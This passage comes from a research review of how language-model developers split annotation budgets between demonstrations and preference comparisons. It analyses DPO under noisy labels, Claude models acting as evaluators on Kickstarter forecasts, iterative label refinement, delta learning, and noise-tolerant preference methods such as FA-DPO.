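This is a weak test of DPO as language-model developers use it, though. When the model is a weighted sum of features and quality is based on squared error, DPO reduces to logistic regression with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. At 100 queries, the regression has ten yes-or-no answers to adjust about 30 weights. Cao and Bayati fix the strength of the penalty in advance and write that the results are not sensitive to it. But a very strong penalty would leave the first-stage model unchanged, and at a budget of 500 that model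 scores about 0.23 by interpolation, higher than the 0.218 that DPO reaches after using the comparisons to adjust it.

### Claude as the evaluator

Cao and Bayati then replace the simulated evaluator with three language models from Anthropic. They give each model the text of eight projects, two forecasts for each project, and a few campaigns with known outcomes as examples. One forecast might be that a project raises half its goal, and the other that it raises one and a half times its goal. The model picks a forecast for each project, and the majority decides the comparison. The table gives the $R^2$ of pure supervised learning, averaged over ten repetitions, and how much the two-stage method raised or lowered it with each model as the evaluator.

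| Total budget | Pure supervised learning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.019 | +0.063 | +0.086 | +0.084 |
| 150 | 0.038 | +0.046 | +0.064 | +0.054 |
| 200 | 0.102 | +0.006 | +0.009 | +0.012 |
| 250 | 0.136 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.007 |
| 300 | 0.176 | −0.025 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| 500 | 0.249 | −0.141 | −0.037 | −0.057 |

With 100 queries, each model beats pure supervised learning in nine of the ten repetitions, but with 500, each beats it in at most one. The evidence that the models do worse than supervised learning at 500 queries is therefore much stronger here than it was with the simulated evaluator.

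At a budget of 500, Haiku's comparisons made the model much worse. The first-stage model, trained on 450 labels, would have scored about 0.23, but after fifty comparisons it scored about 0.11. Haiku's accuracy had already fallen from 59% at the smallest budget to 52% at a budget of 300. If these figures apply to single projects and Haiku's mistakes are independent, the majority over eight projects is right 69% of the time at the smallest budget and 54% at the largest. The search doesn't repeat its questions here, so it can follow answers that are barely better than chance.

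The two larger models were more accurate, with Sonnet at 0.61 to 0.69 and Opus at 0.64 to 0.70. Opus was slightly more accurate but produced a slightly worse model than Sonnet did at five of the six budgets. With ten repetitions, that could easily be chance.

Some of this accuracy could come from memorised outcomes. Csaszar and colleagues used only projects launched after the training data of every model in their tournament ended, and removed the project names. Cao and Bayati's campaigns go back to January 2024, and the prompt includes the project's name and launch date. A language model trained on text about a successful campaign could recognise it and favour the higher forecast. With accuracy at 70% or below, the models clearly haven't memorised most outcomes, but recognising a few well-known projects in each batch could change some majorities. However, the Claude models in the tournament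 (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) ranked near the bottom of the language models, so a different model might be a better evaluator for this task.

### Why the advantage disappears as the budget grows

The results seem to contradict the theory. A larger budget gives a more precise estimate, and the LNCA condition becomes easier to meet as the required precision tightens. Comparisons should therefore do better as the budget grows, as they did in the simulations based on the dot-counting study. On Kickstarter they do worse. (In language-model training the pattern at small budgets seems to be the opposite of Kickstarter's: *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) reports that at a budget of around 1,000 the best split moves towards demonstrations only.)

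Cao and Bayati present the crossover as a confirmation, writing that comparisons are "worthwhile precisely in the label-scarce, high-noise regime". But the experiment varies only how scarce labels are. The label noise $\sigma$ is the same throughout because all the budgets draw on the same campaigns. Scarcity affects the LNCA condition only through the precision a budget allows, and that effect disfavors comparisons.

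Part of the conflict disappears because the simulated evaluator judges a candidate by its mean squared distance from the belief, and squared error gives a $\kappa$ of exactly 1. The LNCA condition then doesn't depend on precision, so there is no reason to expect a larger budget to help or hurt comparisons.

The evaluator's errors could explain why the method using comparisons does worse, because its search can only find what the evaluator believes, while additional labels keep improving the competing method. Xu and colleagues find something similar in their method for smooth functions. Errors in the ranking add a separate term to the squared error, and this term matters only once the other sources of error are small.

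With real people as evaluators, the model would reach this limit very early. If the correlations from the Kickstarter tournament carried over to this task, a model that matched the managers' shared beliefs perfectly would have an $R^2$ of about 0.04, which pure supervised learning passes with around 130 labels. For the most accurate investor, the limit would be about 0.20, which takes around 370 labels. But the limit can't explain why the simulated evaluator stops helping at 250 queries, because the evaluator's belief scores 0.459 and the model it is correcting scores only about 0.15 at that point. The features that Lasso has missed lower the limit, but probably not as far as 0.15.

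Falling accuracy near the truth doesn't explain it either, at least for the simulated evaluator. If it did, the evaluator with a $\gamma$ of 0.01 would keep helping for much longer than the one with a $\gamma$ of 0.25, because its answers stay reliable much closer to the truth. But both break even at about 250 queries, and their scores at 500 are 0.234 and 0.233. Falling accuracy is a good explanation for Haiku, whose answers were close to coin flips at the larger budgets.

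A simpler explanation for the simulated evaluator's results is that there were too few comparisons for the number of weights. As the budget rises from 100 to 500, the number of comparisons rises from ten to fifty, and the average number of features lasso selects rises from 30 to 67. Even at the largest budget there is less than one comparison per weight, and bisection needs several for each direction it searches. If it used five per direction, fifty comparisons would cover ten directions and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

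The searches are also coarse. Each one starts from the same range of steps, −0.6 to 0.6, even when the first-stage model is already good. With an update weight of 0.75, the first answer moves the estimate by 0.2. If the estimate in that direction was already within 0.05 of the correct value, this move makes the model worse until later answers correct it. In the theory, a developer with more labels could start from a narrower range.

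At 100 queries the model is so inaccurate that a coarse correction in one or two directions probably helps a lot. By interpolation, fifteen comparisons raise the first-stage model's $R^2$ by about 0.05 at a budget of 150, while fifty comparisons raise it by only 0.003 at a budget of 500. The benefit at small budgets therefore comes from correcting large errors with few comparisons. The LNCA condition describes a different situation, in which Lasso has found all the right features and a long series of comparisons makes their weights very precise. With 90 labels and 9,828 possible features, Lasso is very unlikely to have found them all.

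To test the condition on these data, Cao and Bayati would have to keep the budget and the evaluator unchanged while adding random errors of different sizes to the training labels. They would also need enough comparisons to complete a search for every selected weight. That means at least hundreds, and far more with the repeated questions their theorems require.

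## Language models trained on unreliable demonstrations

In the crowdfunding tests, Claude was the evaluator, but the model it corrected was a weighted sum of features. Only part of Cao and Bayati's theory applies to language models, though developers who train them also have to choose between paying for answers and paying for comparisons.

| In Cao and Bayati's theory | In language-model training |
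|---|---|
| A label is a number with a random error | A demonstration is a whole reply, and similar prompts often lead to the same mistake |
| Labels find the few features that matter | Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, and demonstrations teach the model what a good reply looks like |
| Each comparison depends on the answers before it | Developers usually collect preferences in batches |
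| Comparisons refine a handful of weights | Comparisons adjust millions or billions of parameters |

Whether the errors follow a pattern matters most. Someone who thinks that a 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel out will make this mistake in every solution where it comes up, and a model trained on those solutions will learn it. More solutions from the same person won't help. Random slips do less harm. A model can't predict when a tired writer will drop a digit, so it mostly learns the correct method that the other solutions share. In a sense, training on demonstrations averages out only the random errors.

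A preference between two replies is harder to interpret than a preference between two prices. With prices, the preference shows whether the estimate should go up or down. But two replies can differ in both reasoning and length, and the preference doesn't show which difference decided it.

### When the same weak model writes and judges

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) deliberately made both the demonstrations and the comparisons unreliable. They used tasks whose answers they could check: school maths problems (the GSM8K dataset), database queries, and general instructions mixed with unsafe requests that the model should refuse.

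For each task, researchers fine-tuned a small language model on correct answers to half the training questions, then used it to generate demonstrations for the other half. They also trained the same model as an evaluator to distinguish correct answers from the poorer ones it had generated earlier in its training. They trained a larger model on the weak demonstrations and then put it through several rounds of DPO. In each round, the larger model generated new replies and the weak evaluator chose between them. In one maths experiment, the small model had 2 billion parameters and the larger one had 7 billion. In another, they had 7 billion and 70 billion.

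After fine-tuning, the larger model was more accurate than its teacher on every task, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. It was still far less accurate than the same model trained on correct answers, so there was plenty of room for the comparisons to improve it. But DPO helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the model worse.

Ye and colleagues explain this by DPO's penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. A weak penalty worked best when the evaluator was always right, but with the unreliable evaluator it let the model learn the evaluator's mistakes (*overoptimisation*), and the model's accuracy fell. Only a narrow range of strong penalties gave any improvement with the unreliable evaluator. But by keeping the model close to its starting point, a strong penalty also makes it harder to correct the mistakes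 the model learned from bad demonstrations.

This is why it matters that both the demonstrations and the comparisons were weak. If the demonstrations are good, the model needs only small corrections, so a strong penalty on changing it does little harm. If the comparisons are good, the developer can weaken the penalty and let the model change a lot. If both are bad, the model needs large changes, but the developer can't trust the comparisons to guide them.

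The same small model wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparisons, so a weaker teacher did both less accurately. The LNCA condition treats label noise and the evaluator's accuracy as separate quantities, so the result does not necessarily contradict it, even though the condition implies that noisier labels make comparisons more worthwhile.

### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

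Ye and colleagues found a better use for the same evaluator. Their method, *iterative label refinement*, changes the training data and then trains the model again:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the original pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts from the half it hasn't seen.
4. Ask the evaluator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
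5. Replace the demonstration if the evaluator prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the choices the evaluator is most confident about.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the whole updated dataset, and repeat.

Step 1 splits the data because a model that answered its training prompts again would often repeat the errors in their demonstrations.

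The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems after training on demonstrations from the 2-billion-parameter model. Ye and colleagues also tried three versions of DPO with loss functions meant to tolerate noise (IPO, cDPO and rDPO), and a fourth that, like their own method, compares the model's answers with the original demonstrations.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
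|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| DPO against the original demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The gain is modest, but all the versions of DPO lost accuracy over the four rounds, while label refinement gained until the third. It also did better than DPO on the other tasks. Extra feedback can't explain the lead, because DPO had three comparisons per prompt to choose from in each round and label refinement had at most one. Label refinement needs more computing, though, since every round involves fine-tuning three models.

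Even a poor evaluator can improve a dataset this way. Suppose the demonstrations and the new answers are each right 35% of the time, independently, and the evaluator picks the right one 60% of the time when only one is right. Of 1,000 prompts, about 228 have a wrong demonstration and a right new answer, and another 228 have the reverse. The evaluator makes about 137 good replacements and 91 bad ones, so the share of correct demonstrations rises by 4.6 percentage points.

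Ye and colleagues write that the evaluator only has to be right more than half the time, which holds if the new answers are at least as accurate as the demonstrations. If only 25% of the new answers were right, the evaluator would have to be right about 62% of the time to avoid making the dataset worse. The comparisons clearly contributed something, because the resulting models got worse on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without consulting the evaluator.

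A wrong choice also does less damage in label refinement than in DPO. In label refinement, it puts one bad demonstration among thousands, and a later round can replace it, whereas in DPO it changes the model that the next round starts from. Like label refinement, the classification method of Xu, Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, uses comparisons to produce labels that an ordinary learning algorithm then trains on.

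### People with a minute to spare

Small models may not make the same kinds of errors as people, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test with online workers. The workers had one to two minutes to write a reply to each of 1,000 general instructions. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps. Other workers had 30 seconds to a minute to choose between two replies. DPO and label refinement each used 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds to train a 70-billion-parameter model.

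GPT-4o judged the results, and label refinement again did better than DPO. But this time DPO also improved the model, slowly with a strong penalty and quickly with a weak one before levelling off. Ye and colleagues point out that this most resembles their simulations with weak demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Under time pressure, people apparently remained fairly good at choosing between replies even when they wrote poor ones. This is some of the best evidence that comparing replies is easier than writing them in language-model training, though the instructions were everyday ones and the workers could have written good replies given more time.

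Repairing the dataset may also become harder over time. Workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round than in the first. Ye and colleagues suggest that the new answers may no longer have been consistently better, or that people found them harder to judge.

### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report an apparently opposite result in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained a stronger model on pairs of weak answers. Fine-tuning on the better answer of each pair made the model worse, but DPO on the pairs made it better.

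The researchers' first dataset was UltraFeedback, a public collection of preferences between replies from many language models. They removed replies from any model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better and used the rest to train two Llama models. In another test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores are averages over eight standard benchmarks.

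| Model and data | Before training | Fine-tuned on the better answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own answers over its sibling's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Geng and colleagues think the training worked because a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it shouldn't imitate either. In the last test, the preferred answers were the model's own, so none was better than what it could already write. When they reversed the preferences, its score fell to 63.2, so the gain came from the direction of the difference and not from DPO in general.

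A toy experiment shows how strong this effect can be. A Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per reply. Fine-tuning it on replies with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where a reply with three headings was preferred to one with two raised the average to 81, and the model turned almost every word into a heading.

If the right number of headings were six, an evaluator in Cao and Bayati's search would start answering "fewer" once the model passed six, and the search would turn back. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so it gets no such correction. Training on a pair that ranks three headings above two pushes the model toward more headings until the penalty or the end of training stops it. This works well for a quality such as accuracy, where more is always better, but not for a price or a weight with a correct value in the middle.

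### Matching a stronger recipe

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale on Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned it on demonstrations and then trained it with DPO on preferences for about 271,000 prompts. The developers generated the answers with models as large as 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o rate them, at a cost of around $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same prompts, but took all the preferred answers from one small model and all the rejected answers from a smaller one, without judging individual pairs. The scores here are averages over eleven benchmarks.

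| Source of the pairs | Score of the preferred model | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original preferences | – | 63.0 |

The preferred models are weaker than Tülu only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the fine-tuned Tülu model's 31.2. Tülu gained an average of 8.1 points on benchmarks where Qwen 3B was better at the start and 2.6 points where Qwen was worse. For Llama 3B, the gains were 8.4 and 1.3 points. So Tülu did improve beyond the models it learned from, but most of the improvement came on tasks where the preferred answers were from a better model.

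Imitation alone doesn't explain the larger gains either. Fine-tuning Tülu on the same kind of answers helped only when they came from Qwen models clearly stronger than Tülu, and even answers from the 72-billion model helped less than DPO with the 3-billion one. (Tülu had already been fine-tuned on strong demonstrations, which may have left little to gain from more of them.)

To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Tülu's score after DPO rose with the average difference in quality between the two answers until that difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made Tülu worse, both with preferred answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO trained Tülu to avoid rejected answers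 that were much better than its own.

### Weak answers and weak judgements

They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Suppose the true rule is a direction $\theta^*$, and every case on one side of it is a yes. A student model has its own direction, and so do two teachers. Let $a_0$, $a_c$ and $a_r$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. A cosine of 1 is a perfect classifier and 0 is guessing. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's answers, and on average each step moves it in the direction

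$$\text{better teacher} - \text{worse teacher},$$

with both directions scaled to length 1. The part of this step that points along $\theta^*$ is $a_c - a_r$. It is positive even if both teachers are worse than the student.

The step also has a part at right angles to $\theta^*$, made up of the teachers' errors. If $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three directions at right angles to $\theta^*$, training initially improves the student when

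$$(a_c - a_r)(1 - a_0^2) > a_0\,\langle e_0,\ e_c - e_r\rangle.$$

The right side is large if the better teacher shares the student's errors more than the worse teacher does. In a space with thousands of dimensions, randomly chosen errors are almost at right angles to each other, so the right side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

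This condition helps explain why DPO worked for them and failed for Ye and colleagues. With the same three accuracies, the left side is about 0.10. If the better teacher's errors all point the same way as the student's, and the worse teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, the right side is about 0.38 and training makes the student worse. Something similar may happen when a weak model both writes the demonstrations and judges the replies. The larger model learns some of the weak model's mistakes, and the weak model can't detect those mistakes when it judges. It may then prefer a reply with one of these mistakes to a correct one, so the preferred replies contain more of the larger model's errors than the rejected ones.

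Geng and colleagues avoided this problem because nobody judged their pairs. They ranked the larger model's answer higher because larger models usually give better answers, and GPT-4o agreed with this ranking on 80.5% of the pairs. Using GPT-4o's choices instead barely changed Tülu's average score, from 63.4 to 62.9. So their answers were weak but mostly ranked correctly. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the rankings were unreliable, and DPO worked for them too when they used an evaluator that was always right.

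The two models also differed in their earlier training. Tülu had already learned from good demonstrations, so it had little to unlearn, while Ye and colleagues' model had learned from bad ones. This difference also explains why fine-tuning on weak answers improved Ye and colleagues' model but made Tülu worse. A pretrained model that can't yet do the task in the right format learns a lot from imperfect examples, but a model that already does the task better than the examples learns to do it worse.

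Nobody seems to have tested fine-tuning a larger model on weak demonstrations and then using DPO to train it to prefer its own answers to the small model's. This would require no evaluator. The larger model's answers are better on average, so most of the preferences would be correct. But the two models would share many errors, and it isn't clear that the differences between their answers would be useful. The experiments in this section all used models released in 2024 or earlier, which are far less capable than those available in 2026.

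### Dividing an annotation budget

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) examines how many demonstrations and how many preferences a developer should buy when both are reasonably good. It reports more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school maths. The budget ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the share of demonstrations ranged from none to all. The rest went to preferences, mostly for DPO.

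Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more examples, a mix of demonstrations and preferences worked better, and the best share of preferences tended to rise with the total. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preferences did as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preferences, so a poor split can require four times as much data for the same performance.

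Training without any demonstrations worked poorly, especially in maths. The pretrained model often answered maths problems with a single word or number, and DPO alone didn't teach it to write out the steps in the required format. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the *cold-start problem*. Spending even a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before DPO solved it and improved results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15–20%. The problem resembles the missed features in Cao and Bayati's theory, because if neither candidate reply works through the problem properly, the model can't learn how to do so from a choice between them.

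This is the reverse of the Kickstarter results, where comparisons helped only at the smallest budgets. The likely reason is that the two models started out lacking different things. The Kickstarter model had almost no information about crowdfunding, so a few comparisons by a well-informed evaluator could correct large errors. A pretrained language model can already do a good deal of arithmetic, but it first needs to learn what kind of answer people want, which a demonstration shows directly.

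Raghavendra and colleagues didn't add noise to their data or measure how accurate the preferences were, so their language-model result doesn't test the theory's explanation, even though the LNCA condition also favours comparisons more as the required precision tightens (if $\kappa$ is below 1). Their preferences also contain much more information than Cao and Bayati's comparisons. Each one comes with two complete replies, and DPO trains the model on the text of both. A good preferred reply therefore partly serves as a demonstration, whereas a manager's choice between two prices gives the developer a single yes-or-no answer.

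Prices could change the best split between demonstrations and preferences, but probably not by much. Generating the maths data with GPT-4o cost Raghavendra and colleagues $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference. For human annotators, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference. They also simulated prices at which a demonstration cost from one-fifth to ten times as much as a preference. Demonstrations alone were the better choice only with small budgets or when a demonstration cost much less than a preference.

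### How many flipped preferences a model can tolerate

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the preferences in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, are noisy. They study two kinds of noise. In the first, each preference is reversed with the same probability $\epsilon$. In the second, people are more likely to err when two replies are close in quality, and their error rate follows the same curve as that of Cao and Bayati's evaluator.

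Their theory covers DPO and several related methods after a limited amount of training, which is closer to practice than assuming that the model fits its data perfectly. It treats each example as a point on a sphere, where one group of examples clusters around one direction and the opposite group around another. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model makes almost no mistakes on new examples, even with many reversed preferences. When the clusters are loose, the number of preferences needed grows at least as fast as

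$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2\,(1-2\epsilon)^2},$$

leaving out logarithms, where $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are (it has nothing to do with the expertise scale). The quantity $1-2\epsilon$ is the evaluator's margin (right answers minus wrong ones), and the cost again grows as one over its square.

| Reversed preferences | Margin | Preferences needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
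| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

At this rate, a dataset with 25% random errors is about as useful as a clean dataset a quarter of its size. Matching a clean dataset therefore takes about four times as many examples, which is a large increase but often feasible.

Im and Li checked the pattern on Llama models, using statements that a model with a given trait would or wouldn't agree with. Noise reduced accuracy less when a trait's two groups of statements were far apart in the model's internal representation. An instruction-tuned model separated the groups best and tolerated the most noise, while a smaller model did worst at both. So the same preferences can be adequate for one model and too noisy for another. But these tasks are much simpler than writing a good reply, because the model only has to sort statements into two groups.

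The estimate also depends on annotators' errors being independent of the content of the replies. If annotators always prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training on more of their preferences teaches the model to sound confident.

### When errors depend on the example

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, allow the chance of an error to vary from pair to pair. They assume that a person first forms a true preference, and that distraction or some other outside influence then reverses it with probability $\epsilon_x$, which depends on the pair. If $p$ is the probability that the recorded winner is truly preferred, the probability of seeing this record is

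$$(1-\epsilon_x)\,p + \epsilon_x\,(1-p).$$

Their method, FA-DPO, fits this formula instead of $p$ alone. It estimates $\epsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two replies, the probabilities the language model assigns to them and the strength of its preference between them. Training alternates between updating these estimates and updating the language model. If a pair looks reliable, the method works like ordinary DPO. If $\epsilon_x$ is one half, it ignores the pair, and if $\epsilon_x$ is above one half, it reverses the recorded preference.

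Xu and colleagues tested the method by reversing up to 40% of the preferences in a dataset. Accuracy in the table is how often the trained model ranks new pairs correctly. The win rate is how often another language model prefers the trained model's replies to those of the fine-tuned model it was trained from.

| Model, on UltraFeedback | Reversed | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
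|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

FA-DPO recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the test favors it because Xu and colleagues chose which preferences to reverse with a model of the same form as the one FA-DPO uses to detect them. However, they let FA-DPO use only the lengths of the replies to detect reversals in these tests, so that it wouldn't match the simulated errors too closely. On the original data, with no added errors, FA-DPO ranked pairs more accurately than DPO, but its replies were no better.

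Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of replies. When 40% of the preferences were reversed, the small Pythia model trained with DPO ranked new pairs little better than chance, but its win rate fell by less than three percentage points.

FA-DPO can't represent a consistent bias in one direction. It uses the average length of the two replies and the size of the difference between them, but not which reply is longer. It can therefore learn that people make more mistakes when the lengths differ, but not that their mistakes favour the longer reply. If annotators lean towards long replies, a language model trained with FA-DPO will still learn to write them.
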